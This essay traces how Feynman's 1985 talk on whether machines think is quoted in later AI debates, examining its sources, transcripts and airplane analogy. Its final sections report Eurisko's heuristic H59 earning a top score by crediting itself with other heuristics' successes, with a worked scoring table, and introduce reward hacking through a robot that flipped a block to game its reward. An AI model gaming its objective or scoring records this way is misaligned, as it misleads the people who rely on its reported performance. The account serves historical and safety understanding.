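# How Richard Feynman's 1985 "Can Machines Think?" talk is cited in later AI debates

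## The 1985 talk and how it spread online

Richard Feynman (1918–1988) was an American theoretical physicist who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War and taught for decades at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics. He was also gifted at lecturing to the public, and recordings of his talks still circulate online.

One of those recordings is a talk for lay people on how computers work, given on 26 September 1985. At the end, he answered two audience questions about machine intelligence. An 18-minute excerpt with those questions and answers ("the clip") is on YouTube as "Richard Feynman: Can Machines Think?". People quote it in arguments about artificial general intelligence, whether machines understand anything, and AI systems that cheat at their tasks.

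Feynman was familiar with AI, though he was not a researcher in the field. In *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, Mjolsness (2022) recalls Feynman's interest in AI and neural networks in the mid-1980s. In the video, Feynman wears a T-shirt from Thinking Machines, the company where he worked with the computer designer Danny Hillis on a machine made of many small processors.

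### The filing clerk and the two questions

Most of the talk is about filing. Commenters quote one passage more than once in HN Theater's *Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*, a collection of forum posts about the video. In it, Feynman complained that "everyone names everything a little bit wrong" and gave the computer as an example. Its main job is to store, find and move data, not to do arithmetic, he said, so "data handler" would have been a better name.

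To show how electronics could do that kind of work, he began with a human file clerk and made the clerk dumber and faster by stages, until a circuit could take over. Extra steps, explicit enough to follow without understanding them, replace the clerk's judgment, and the machine is fast enough to carry them out. The blogger Nikola Danaylov (2013), in *Richard Feynman on How Computers Think [or Not]*, gives his favorite line from the video as Feynman's definition of a computer: "a glorified, high-class, very fast but stupid filing system".

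During the questions, someone asked whether there would ever be a machine that thinks like human beings and is more intelligent than they are. Feynman said machines would not think like human beings, because engineers build for efficiency with the materials they have, and he compared airplanes with birds. He said that whether machines would be more intelligent depended on what intelligence meant. He listed some things that computers already did better than people, such as arithmetic and remembering long lists of numbers, and some that they did badly, above all recognizing a person at a distance or matching a smudged fingerprint.

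*Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an online transcript, gives the other question as "Can computers discover new ideas and relationships by themselves?" Feynman replied that it depended on what one meant by "themselves". He talked about theorem proving and weather forecasting, and made fun of people who also want the machine to feel good or understand what it is doing. He finished with a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (Eurisko, though Feynman does not name it in the transcript), which won a naval war game and also found a way to cheat at its own scoring.

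People who watch only the clip miss what some of his words refer to. When Feynman asks "what kind of a file clerk can't be imitated by the machine", he is returning to a point he had left unfinished earlier in the talk, and his answer is the clerk in the fingerprint department. He introduces Lenat's program as "again, a filing cabinet". He seems to have seen a program that learned as still the same stupid clerk, now with some advice about which drawer to open first. Such advice is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing which possibilities a program tries first.

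The clip's title was also added later, and it doesn't quite match what the audience asked. "Can machines think?" comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Pineda (2021), in *Inteligencia Artificial y Natural*, dates the start of AI as an academic discipline to that article and notes that the question was extraordinary at a time when people believed only humans could think. Feynman's questioner asked about machines thinking *like human beings*, and Feynman said "no" to that narrower question. Taking his "no" as an answer to the title would wrongly imply that he denied machines could think at all.

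### Where and when he gave it

Technology Networks' *Richard Feynman*, a page that shares the clip, dates the talk to 26 September 1985. So does the online library organism.earth, which lists the talk as Feynman (1985), *Hardware, Software and Heuristics*. But organism.earth also reprints the talk's YouTube description word for word, and may well have taken the date from it. If Technology Networks did the same, the two pages count as only one source for the day. No source gives a different day, and the year has better support, since a commenter who watched the opening titles also put the lecture in 1985.

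The same commenter is also the source for the original title, writing in October 2014 that the opening screen reads "Richard Feynman: The Computers From the Inside Out". The Estate of Richard Feynman lists a video under nearly the same name, without a date or place.

Forum commenters place the talk at the Esalen Institute, a retreat center in Big Sur, California, and one describes the listeners as "a New Age crowd". The commenters are very probably right about the location. SFU's *Video Tapes*, a list of films held by the physics department at Simon Fraser University in Canada, lists "Computers from the Inside Out" as a tape of Esalen workshops. The department first compiled the list in 1999, long before people were arguing about the clip. According to the product text in PaperBackSwap's *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop*, the producer Faustin Bray put on workshops with Feynman at Esalen every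 year from 1983 to 1986, and the 1984 and 1985 workshops lasted five days and were titled "Idiosyncratic Thinking".

Lewis reports in *Feynman 1984 talk on Tiny Machines on You Tube* that Feynman spoke at the 1984 workshop on 25 October about building machines at the smallest scales. Another forum commenter also places the computer talk at a meeting called "Idiosyncratic Thinking", which would make it part of the 1985 workshop. Both 26 September 1985 and the day of the 1984 talk were Thursdays, which is consistent with this but weak evidence for it.

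WordSpike's *Richard Feynman* (2025) contradicts all this, describing Feynman taking the questions in "a dimly lit lecture hall at Caltech", with applause swelling at the end. The page looks like the output of an automatic summarizer. A program with no information about the venue would be likely to choose Caltech because Feynman taught there. The tape list is much better evidence.

### From tape to YouTube

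For years, people bought or borrowed recordings of the talk. Bray and her partner Brian Wallace sold the Esalen recordings by mail through their company, Sound Photosynthesis. That changed on 2 June 2012, when a YouTube channel called Muon Ray uploaded the full lecture as "Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture".

The name stuck, though it describes the lecture poorly. The commenter who noticed the original title complained that the lecture is about basic hardware, not heuristics, which is fair except for the closing minutes. Muon Ray's description calls the question of whether a computer could in principle imitate human thought "a major theme of this lecture", but it is a theme only of the answers at the end.

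Sites that reposted the video also copied its description. In October 2012, two blogs that collect free lectures posted the video with nearly the same text, in *Computers from the Inside Out by Richard Feynman* (2012) and *New Richard Feynman Video Lectures and Talks* (2012). Danaylov used most of the description in November 2013. insideHPC's *Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture* did the same in March 2014 and added one remark, that Feynman's account of heuristics was a precursor of machine learning. These pages therefore agree about the talk's subject mostly because they copied the same paragraph.

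The best record of how people received the full video comes from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where readers vote for links with points. HN Theater gathers the forum's mentions of Muon Ray's upload from 30 December 2012 to April 2022 and counts 260 points and 34 comments. Readers submitted the video fourteen times in that period. Most submissions got a handful of points or fewer, while two, in November 2018 and June 2020, got 204 of the 260 points. It seems that a few people rediscovered the video every year and that it twice reached the front page by luck.

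The programmers like Feynman's comparison of a computer to a clerk, and they recommend the talk to each other as the one to send anyone who asks how a computer works. One uses the comparison to explain graphics chips, describing them as thousands of dumb clerks with a single boss shouting the same instruction at all of them. Another marvels that Feynman was already discussing governments that hoard files on their citizens. Only a few mention the questions at the end of the talk. One is surprised at how little had changed in thirty years, and another, in the 2018 thread, finds it interesting that Feynman named pattern recognition as the computer's weak spot, though by then it was no longer much of a weakness.

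Two later versions drew attention to the end of the talk. Lex Clips, the YouTube channel for excerpts from Lex Fridman's podcast, posted the questions and answers as a separate clip with Turing's question as the title. In December 2019, Jørgen Veisdal published a transcript with commentary in Cantor's Paradise, a Medium publication. The clip contains both answers, but a reposted copy of Veisdal's transcript stops before the question about new ideas, so it includes Feynman's airplane comparison and omits his discussion of Lenat's program. What people cite from the talk can therefore depend on which version they found.

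### Where the texts disagree

No authorized transcript of the answers is in general circulation, and the versions that people quote from differ in places where the difference matters.

Transcribers punctuate Feynman's chess remark differently, which changes its meaning. In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, he asks himself, "are they better chess players than any human being possibly can be? Yes", then says the odd phrase "I'll get you someday" and observes that computers already beat most people. In this version, he flatly predicts that machines will play better than any human ever could. Other transcribers end the question at "any human being" and make "possibly can be, yes" the answer, so Feynman only allows that machines may one day beat everybody, a much more ordinary view in 1985. WordSpike's paraphrase, that machines "could eventually beat masters", is close to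 this milder reading.

YouTube's captions can't show which reading is right if they resemble the quotations in WordSpike, which lack punctuation and begin Feynman's answer with "First of all they think like human beings I would say no". Only his pauses on the recording could settle the question. The milder reading sounds more like speech and makes better sense of "someday". But the part that is safe to quote is the end of the remark, that computers were "better chess players than most human beings right now", because its meaning doesn't depend on a question mark.

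Three sources give different versions of the clip's last words. After Feynman says that we are getting close to intelligent machines, Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* has him add that they are showing "the necessary weaknesses of intelligence". WordSpike ends the phrase with "intelligent", and *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* ends it with "intelligent machines".

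Feynman probably said "intelligence", which speech-recognition software transcribed as "intelligent", and a program that tidied the captions then added a noun to finish the phrase. This is a guess from the pattern of the errors, but it explains all three versions, and only Open Culture's doesn't look machine-generated. The wording affects the meaning because people share the weaknesses of intelligence but might not share those of intelligent machines.

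A worse problem appears a few lines earlier, and people rarely mention it. After describing how Lenat's program cheated, Feynman warns that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will get "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". The 2025 transcript then has him say "don't pay attention to the problem of sneakily evolving" a psychological distortion. As printed, this is advice not to worry. If a comma replaces "of", the words become examples of those crazy ways, in which the machine pays no attention to the problem, or sneakily evolves a distortion and does the same thing over and over. The context strongly favors this second reading.

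The same transcript is labeled "Generated by AI" and comes with a promise to preserve the original text "as much as possible". It adds section headings and a concluding summary that are not Feynman's, and it garbles the story of Lenat's program with phrases like "this toy boy". The transcript is good enough to show the order and gist of what Feynman said, but his exact words, especially in the Lenat story, need checking against the recording.

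### Interest after ChatGPT

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, may have sent people back to the talk, but there is little dated evidence, and machines produced much of that evidence.

The transcript labeled "Generated by AI" dates from June 2025. *Richard Feynman on AI* (2025) appeared on the same website that month. It marks Feynman's predictions right or wrong, carries the same label, and names its author as Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. WordSpike's summary is from 20 September 2025. *Richard Feynman's View*, from April 2026, is another summary that looks automatically generated. Such pages take very little effort to make, and programs produce them for videos of every kind. They are evidence that somebody fed the clip to a summarizer, but give little indication of how many people watched it.

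They also introduce new mistakes. *Richard Feynman's View* attributes Lenat's program to Marvin Minsky, a much more famous AI researcher. WordSpike says the program won its championship "three years running", but Feynman says that it won twice and that Lenat could not enter the third year.

Open Culture's article differs in that a named writer, Colin Marshall, wrote it for human readers. It is undated, but Marshall puts the talk "40 years ago", so it is from about 2025. He writes that the question of whether computers will ever think has grown more complicated in recent years, and that machine learning has overtaken what Feynman said about recognizing faces. Marshall returns to the clip because of present-day AI, though the 40th anniversary may also have prompted the article.

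Some writers who use Feynman to judge today's AI don't rely on the 1985 talk. Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* imagines him at a product demonstration that works flawlessly once, and takes its standard from his 1974 Caltech commencement speech, which called for "utter honesty" about experiments. Such an article is evidence of interest in Feynman and AI, but not of interest in the clip.

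Interest in the talk before ChatGPT is easier to document. The blog posts of 2012 to 2014, the fourteen Hacker News submissions and Veisdal's transcript all predate the chatbot, and Mjolsness's recollections appeared three months before it. In 2014, insideHPC's writer was already reading the talk as being about AI.

Hacker News data can't show whether interest in the talk rose after 2022, because HN Theater's record stops in April of that year. The record also covers only Muon Ray's upload, and it would not reflect a surge in views. View counts for the two videos from before and after November 2022 would be much better evidence, but none of the articles and posts about the talk gives them.

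## The airplane comparison in arguments about general intelligence

Feynman argued that machines would not think like human beings because engineers make things run as efficiently as they can with the materials they have, and a computer's materials aren't nerves. Somebody who wants a machine that moves fast over the ground could copy a cheetah, he said, but it's easier to use wheels. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, using a propeller or a jet engine and burning gasoline. He concluded that later machines "are not going to think like people think in that sense".

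Feynman then applied the comparison to intelligence, using arithmetic as his example. He said computers add differently from people and do it better, and the method doesn't matter because the answers are the same. Making a computer add the human way would be "going backwards", since people are slow at it and make mistakes. He read fourteen digits aloud and asked if anyone could repeat them. He said a computer could take 50,000 and give them back in any order.

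### Will not, cannot or need not

Some writers take from this that machines will never think like us. Alvy (2025) put that reading in the headline of a December post on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, *Richard Feynman en 1985 sobre por qué las máquinas nunca pensarían*. Alvy describes Feynman as openly rejecting the idea that a machine could come to think like a human being, and judges him right on the essentials because today's models run on statistics, optimization and huge amounts of data.

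Other writers conclude from the same lines that machines needn't think like us to outperform us. *Can Machines THINK?* (2026), an anonymous and probably machine-written blog post, uses the airplane comparison to support a rule that "intelligence should be judged by results, not by process". Colin Marshall's article for Open Culture suggests something similar. Marshall grants that someone could perhaps design a computer to do sums in our slow, error-prone way, but asks why anyone would want to.

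Feynman's words fit "need not" better than "never". Alvy's translation of the key sentence drops "in that sense", a phrase that limits the claim a good deal. It refers to the sense in which a jet doesn't fly like a bird, which is that it uses a different mechanism. Feynman also doesn't say that a humanlike machine is impossible. Engineers could try to build the mechanical cheetah, but he expects them not to bother. That is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and it could turn out wrong if somebody found a good reason to copy the brain.

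"Need not think like us to surpass us" also slightly overstates Feynman's claim. He says this outright about arithmetic. He expects intelligence to go "exactly the same way", but he leaves open whether machines will be more intelligent overall, saying that intelligence must be defined first.

A forum comment preserved by HN Theater argues that birds are "limited by evolution" and "not an optimal design", and that the same is true of human intelligence. The commenter tentatively recalls Feynman addressing this in the questions. In the transcripts he says something close to it, but he talks about materials, never about evolution, and he doesn't call the bird a poor design. The commenter may still be right about birds. Nautilus' *Most Bird Wings Aren’t Optimized for Flight* (2026) reports that University of Bristol researchers reached that conclusion after mapping the wing shapes that could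 appear in nature. The wing research doesn't show whether brains leave as much room for improvement.

### What an airplane proves

An airplane is an existence proof that flight doesn't require flapping wings, and would be one even if nobody knew why it stayed up. It doesn't show that another machine without flapping wings will fly.

Feynman could use the airplane as an example because people had been flying airplanes for more than eighty years. For general intelligence, he had only a natural example, like the bird, and no working machine. His closest equivalent to the airplane was machine arithmetic, which is unusually easy to judge because everybody agrees on the right answer to a sum, so one can compare answers and ignore the method. People don't agree in the same way on what an intelligent machine has to produce.

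Dileep George, an AI researcher then at the company Vicarious, makes a related objection in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). George complains that people often use "airplanes do not flap their wings" as a reason to ignore biology. A comic strip in the paper shows a flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds, writes down an objective for flight and ends up with a catapult. George allows that a catapult is sometimes better than flying, but warns that the successes of deep learning may differ from human intelligence as a catapult's throw differs from flight. For example, one program played the video game Breakout at "human level", but George's team found that even a change in brightness, which wouldn't bother a person, badly hurt its play.

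George doesn't name Feynman and treats the line about wings as a commonplace, so the paper is not evidence that the 1985 talk influenced anyone. George's objection applies only partly to Feynman's argument, because Feynman was predicting what engineers would do, not telling them to ignore the brain. The catapult example also shows that the wording of the goal matters, since a catapult would meet the description "gets through the air" but not "takes off, steers and lands." George adds that the idea of flying without flapping came from watching eagles soar.

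People also use flight to argue about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character called Shorty forecasts the airplane's arrival from the date when engines would match bird muscle in power for their weight, and the historical data support this forecast. The essay also raises the obvious objection that builders with a good enough engine would still need a design. They might have to find one by trial and error, through generations of crashed machines, much as evolution did. Feynman's comparison doesn't help settle this because it doesn't address how long the search for a design takes.

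### Machines that learn from human writing

Feynman pictured an engineer who picks a method because it works well. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, develops methods that nobody chose as it learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. People wrote most of that text, so one might expect the model to pick up human ways of thinking.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tests this on Feynman's own example by examining how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate sum while the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school. It had apparently learned this explanation from people but developed its actual method on its own. *Understanding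 Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) classes this mechanism as distinct from both human methods and the cleaner algorithms that specialized models learn.

So Feynman's conclusion holds for this sum, but not for the reason he gave, since training produced the method without any engineer judging it efficient. The sum is also only one small task, and Anthropic says its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

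Some evidence, however, suggests a similarity between human and machine thinking. In November 2025, MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reported on an experiment by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave seven types of problem to people and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They timed the people and counted the tokens (small chunks of text) that the models generated while working. The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and a set of puzzles with colored grids took the most of both. Fedorenko called the convergence striking and said that the builders of these models "don't care if they do it like humans", which is very nearly Feynman's premise.

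People disagree about how much the match means. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computational cost and cites several published replies for and against the finding. Even if the match is real, it may come from the problems themselves, since a puzzle with more steps takes longer for any solver that has to go through them. Similarly, airplanes and birds both have wings because both need lift from the air.

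The research is less settled than Alvy's flat statement that current AIs don't think like humans. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that language models tend to process language differently from humans. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the following month, points to recent evidence of "striking similarities to human cognition" in how the models represent and process information. Both could be right at different levels of detail.

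### "Better than anybody"

Before he got to the cheetah, Feynman complained that people want a machine to be "better than anybody, not just better than us". He said a program that beats them at chess doesn't impress them much, and they ask how it would do against the masters, as though they were all masters themselves. The machine then has to match the best person at everything, which he thought was "hard on the machine". Later he added that people always look for one thing they can still do better than a computer. He pointed out that they no longer worry that machines are stronger than they are, though it must have bothered them once.

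Jørgen Veisdal (2019), in *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the chess complaint as an example of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, and quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's line, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The complaint is related to the AI effect but differs from it, because Feynman's spectators still think chess takes intelligence and have only raised the standard from an ordinary player to a master.

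Veisdal's title also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Feynman didn't use the term, and his airplane comparison is mostly about how a machine works, which the definition of AGI doesn't specify. His most relevant remark is in the second answer, where he said that computers couldn't yet do everything a person can, but that it was very difficult to define precisely anything people do that a computer would never be able to do.

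Feynman's complaint about masters still matters because definitions of AGI differ on whose ability sets the standard. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, a speaker for ARC Prize, an organization that runs reasoning tests for AI, says that AGI will have arrived once nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI can't. ARC Prize tests its problems on average people, so the complaint about masters doesn't apply. Feynman's other complaint seems to apply, since under this definition people have to keep looking for something the machine can't do. But that seems harmless, even useful, when the purpose is to find out where a machine fails, and Feynman was making fun of people who did it to reassure themselves.

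### The remarks of 1985 and the machines of 2026

Feynman was careful to limit most of his claims about what computers did badly to the computers of his time. He said that recognizing things was difficult for them "at the present time" and that matching fingerprints was "almost possible". Alvy reports that Feynman considered such tasks impossible for the systems of the day, and marks him wrong. That description is roughly fair for faces, since Feynman said nobody could find a procedure that worked at a reasonable speed, but it is too strong for fingerprints. What later machines can do also doesn't show that he was wrong about the machines of 1985.

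Chess is the clearest case, and computers there have met even the standard that Feynman thought unfair. Grandmasters were still stronger than computers in 1985, as Veisdal notes, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Engines now start with pieces missing to give people a chance. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games for prize money between 19 strong players and versions of the engine Leela, most of which played a rook down. An extra rook used to guarantee a master the win, but it may not any longer. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player rated over 2500 who could come out ahead over thirty fast games, with the engine giving up its queen for a knight. The Spectator, writing about games in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had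 an extra knight, calls the gap a "chasm between man and machine".

Feynman first said that we can "easily make machines that are better than us" at forecasting the weather, but a little later said only that it was "not at all inconceivable" that machines would someday do it faster and more accurately than people. They would search more old records for similar conditions and add longer calculations from the laws of physics. Forecasters now use programs based on records and programs based on physics, including some that learn from decades of past weather. Feynman expected people to supply the procedure, but the learning programs work out much of it from the records.

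Machines have long since caught up with people at recognizing faces and matching fingerprints. Alvy writes that a computer can compare even a partial print with millions of others in less time than it takes to drink a coffee. Veisdal thinks the difficulty Feynman described is the one that supervised machine learning later solved, by having programs learn from labeled examples. This fits well with Feynman's example of loading in lots of pictures of a man called Jack, when the next view of Jack will differ in lighting, distance and the tilt of his head.

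Veisdal also says that Feynman implicitly addresses the bias–variance tradeoff, which is a stretch. A model's average squared error on new cases is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and unavoidable noise. Bias comes from assumptions that are too crude, as when a program identifies Jack only by his hair color. Variance comes from fitting the examples too closely, as when the program memorizes every photo and would have learned something different from another set. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Feynman describes a problem like the memorizing program's but never mentions the opposite mistake.

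AI still struggles with vision in general, even if not with faces. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 language models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, not the failure rate on visual questions, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

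*HumanSightBench* (2026) is a separate test of visual perception. On 16% of its 2,876 items, all eight models failed in all three runs. That result excludes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later. So Feynman's examples are out of date, but his broader observation that people do some kinds of seeing "in a snap" while machines struggle is still partly true.

Feynman was least encouraging about machines making discoveries. He said programs could prove geometry theorems once someone had turned the search for a proof into a definite procedure, but he called this an "elaborate and dumb way" to do it and said finding new relationships was hard. In 2026, OpenAI published AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Although language models still make mistakes when counting mugs, Kelly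 and colleagues cite this work as an example of how far the models have come.

Feynman's caveat about the words "by themselves" still applies to the Navier–Stokes work. Kelly and colleagues call it "AI-assisted", which leaves open how much of the idea came from the machines.

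## Feynman's Eurisko story and AI systems that game their objectives

Feynman's main example of a computer finding new ideas was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University. Lenat gave it heuristics, such as trying an extreme case or looking for an analogy, rather than a fixed procedure. The program kept a score for each heuristic, raised that score slightly when the heuristic helped produce a better result, and tried those with high scores first.

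Lenat first used the program on a naval game played in California. As Feynman told it, each player designed a navy on a budget, using a thick rulebook that listed the cost and strength of every gun and piece of armor. Lenat won with "one great big battleship" that carried all the armor. It looked silly but beat the normal designs when the players did the calculations. The organizers changed the rules to stop the battleship, and the next year Lenat won with 100,000 tiny boats, each with a single gun. Opponents could easily sink any one of these "lousy little gnats" but not all of them. Lenat wasn't allowed to play in the third year.

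Then Feynman described two bugs. Lenat ran the program overnight, and one morning he found a heuristic to ignore any heuristic that hadn't won. (The transcript is garbled here, so the exact rule is uncertain.) The rule saved a lot of time, but it would keep the program from ever trying anything new, because a new heuristic can't win until the program tries it.

After Lenat fixed that bug, heuristic 693 had a score of 999 out of 1,000. The program had used it more and more all night, and it seemed to solve every problem. Lenat looked at the heuristic and found that it was an instruction to always assign credit to heuristic 693. Feynman thought both bugs showed intelligence.

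### How a useless rule gets the top score

Credit assignment means deciding which parts of a system to credit for a success. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how it can go wrong.

Suppose a program has four heuristics, each starting with 500 points. Each success adds 10 points to every heuristic that the program's records list as a contributor. In one night, the program has 30 successes, of which heuristic A produces 15, B produces 10 and C produces 5. Heuristic D produces none and only changes the records. It might add its own name to every success, or also remove the other names.

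| Heuristic | Successes it produced | Score with accurate records | Score if D adds its name | Score if D takes all the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 650 | 650 | 500 |
| B | 10 | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| C | 5 | 550 | 550 | 500 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 800 | 800 |

If D only adds its name, the program can still rank A as more useful than C, but if D takes all the credit, the program loses that information as well. D comes first either way, so the next night the program will try it first and have less time for A.

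The arithmetic is correct in every column, but the program calculates scores from records that the heuristics can change. Lenat could have caught D by repeating the night's run without it, since the program would still have had its 30 successes. But checking hundreds of heuristics this way would take hundreds of extra runs.

A program can also misassign credit without any tampering. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* gives an example from the fleet game. Ships with energy guns kept losing because their opponents could carry enough armor to be safe from the guns, and Eurisko cut the guns' score from 500 to 100. But the heuristic it drew from these defeats was that a weapon unable to hit anything at one distance probably isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but range wasn't the main reason the guns had failed.

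### What Lenat recorded

The 1983 paper describes a bug very close to the second one Feynman described. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly reached a score of 999, and Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. H59 had earned its score by listing itself as a discoverer whenever the program made a high-scoring conjecture.

Feynman gave the right score but the wrong heuristic number, unless Lenat used a different number when he spoke about it. Feynman mentions having heard Lenat give a talk on the program, and he may have got the story there. In Feynman's version, the rule also gets a little more credit. H59 listed itself as *one* of the discoverers, as in the fourth column of the table, while "always assign credit to heuristic 693" seems closer to the last column.

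Lenat found this kind of bug hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

Feynman's first bug also has a likely counterpart in Lenat's account. Lenat describes a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first, which solved the problem. In Feynman's version, the rule is against heuristics that haven't won, and Lenat fixes the bug. But both rules apply to themselves, since a new rule against heuristics that haven't won hasn't won anything either. They are probably the same story, though a cleaner transcript might show otherwise.

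Neither bug seems to have played a part in the tournament wins. Lenat describes both under Eurisko's work on heuristics, separately from the fleets. Three heuristics that he added for the fleet game are numbered 61 to 63, so if he numbered heuristics in order, H59 existed before Eurisko started playing. Feynman also describes the bugs and the game separately, but people who retell the story often conflate them.

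Feynman was much less accurate about the game. It was Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat calls the task "naval fleet design", which probably explains why Feynman described a navy. The 1981 tournament was in San Mateo, California, but the 1982 one was in Baltimore. Feynman also recalled fifty machines from "a Packard company or something like that", while Lenat says he used one or more Xerox computers.

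Feynman's single battleship is nearly the reverse of Eurisko's actual 1981 fleet, which had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. The other players usually had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on interviews with Lenat, describes how the fleet won the tournament's first battle. The opponent sank fifty of Eurisko's ships but lost nineteen of its own twenty, and Eurisko had 46 left. Feynman gave the same explanation for the little boats a year later.

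Feynman's tiny boats are closer to the truth, since most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armor. But his 100,000 is far too many. The 1981 rules limited a fleet to 100 ships, and Lenat doesn't give a number for 1982. Feynman's numbers also make the program look more extreme than it was. One general rule it derived from its battles was to choose a "nearly—but not quite—extreme solution", which is why it entered 96 ships instead of 100.

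It's also unclear whether the organizers banned Lenat. In his 1983 paper, he looked forward to that July's tournament and listed some of the new rules. Lenat later told Johnson that the organizers had asked him not to compete again and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won. Players in the forum discussion *eurisko lives* aren't sure whether he was asked to stay away or chose to.

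None of these mistakes affects the main point. A program that scored its own heuristics did produce one that got a nearly perfect score by assigning itself credit for other heuristics' work, and the program's creator published this two years before Feynman's talk.

Feynman's omission of Lenat's help matters more, because the audience had asked whether computers could discover things *by themselves*. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. About every twelve hours of running time, he reviewed the results, threw out heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 win 60/40 between himself and the program, and said neither could have won alone. In Feynman's version, Lenat comes in each morning and reads the results, so someone who knows only that version would think Eurisko had much less help than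 it did.

### Doubts about the wins

Almost everything people know about Eurisko comes from Lenat. Some details also appear in Johnson's article, which took them from Lenat and his paper. For forty years, outsiders couldn't check much of this against the program because Lenat never released the code.

Johnson's and Lenat's figures are consistent. Johnson says the program fought about 10,000 simulated battles of two to thirty minutes each before the first tournament. Lenat gives a total of 1,300 hours of computing by the time of the paper. If all of that time had gone into those battles, they would have averaged just under eight minutes, within Johnson's range. The slow, armored fleet and the fast, unarmored one were entries in different years, so the accounts of them don't contradict each other.

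In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding Eurisko's source code in late 2023 in an archive of old Stanford files, together with files related to Traveller. Lenat's files in the archive had been password-protected until his death that year. Another user later got Eurisko running "with almost no changes".

This establishes that Eurisko was a real program that ran, but not how much of the winning fleet came from it or whether H59 behaved as Lenat said. A new run that arrived at a similar fleet without daily help would be good evidence of the program's contribution, and one that produced another self-crediting rule would be good evidence for Lenat's account of H59, but White_Flame reports neither.

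Chris Hallquist raised a different doubt in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He suspected that the wins revealed more about the game than about Eurisko, because anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer might have found a winning fleet. He proposed testing this by trying to win with well-known methods. None of the replies mentions anyone having done so.

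Lenat's paper gives some support to both sides. He wrote that most battles were "tactically trivial" and that fleet design decided them, as Hallquist had heard. But he thought a systematic or random search would probably fail, because each ship had about fifty features with around ten options apiece, or roughly 10^50 possible designs per ship. The game's designers had also used a computer to look for the best fleet, and the result was a fleet of about twenty giant ships. This differs somewhat from the test Hallquist wanted, because the designers used linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of simplified equations, while Eurisko learned by fighting battles.

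Lenat says the 1981 runner-up used a fleet similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, which may be the best evidence for Hallquist's view. Unless the runner-up also had an unusual program, a person had found much of the same strategy without Eurisko.

Several people who replied to Hallquist thought Lenat deserved more of the credit. One argued that 60/40 probably overstates Eurisko's share, since Lenat was trying to promote his software. Another suggested that automating the dice and bookkeeping alone would have been a large advantage, because it let Lenat play far more games than anyone else. Both points are plausible, and the second fits with Hallquist's. Lenat says Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but nobody else was there to confirm it, so it's safer to say that Lenat won with Eurisko's help than that Eurisko won.

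The doubts about the tournaments don't apply to H59, because a program can have a flaw in its scoring whether or not it is good at designing fleets. Lenat also had less reason to invent an embarrassing bug than to exaggerate a victory, although the bug does make a good story.

### The story in work on reward hacking

Researchers now call this sort of behavior reward hacking or specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

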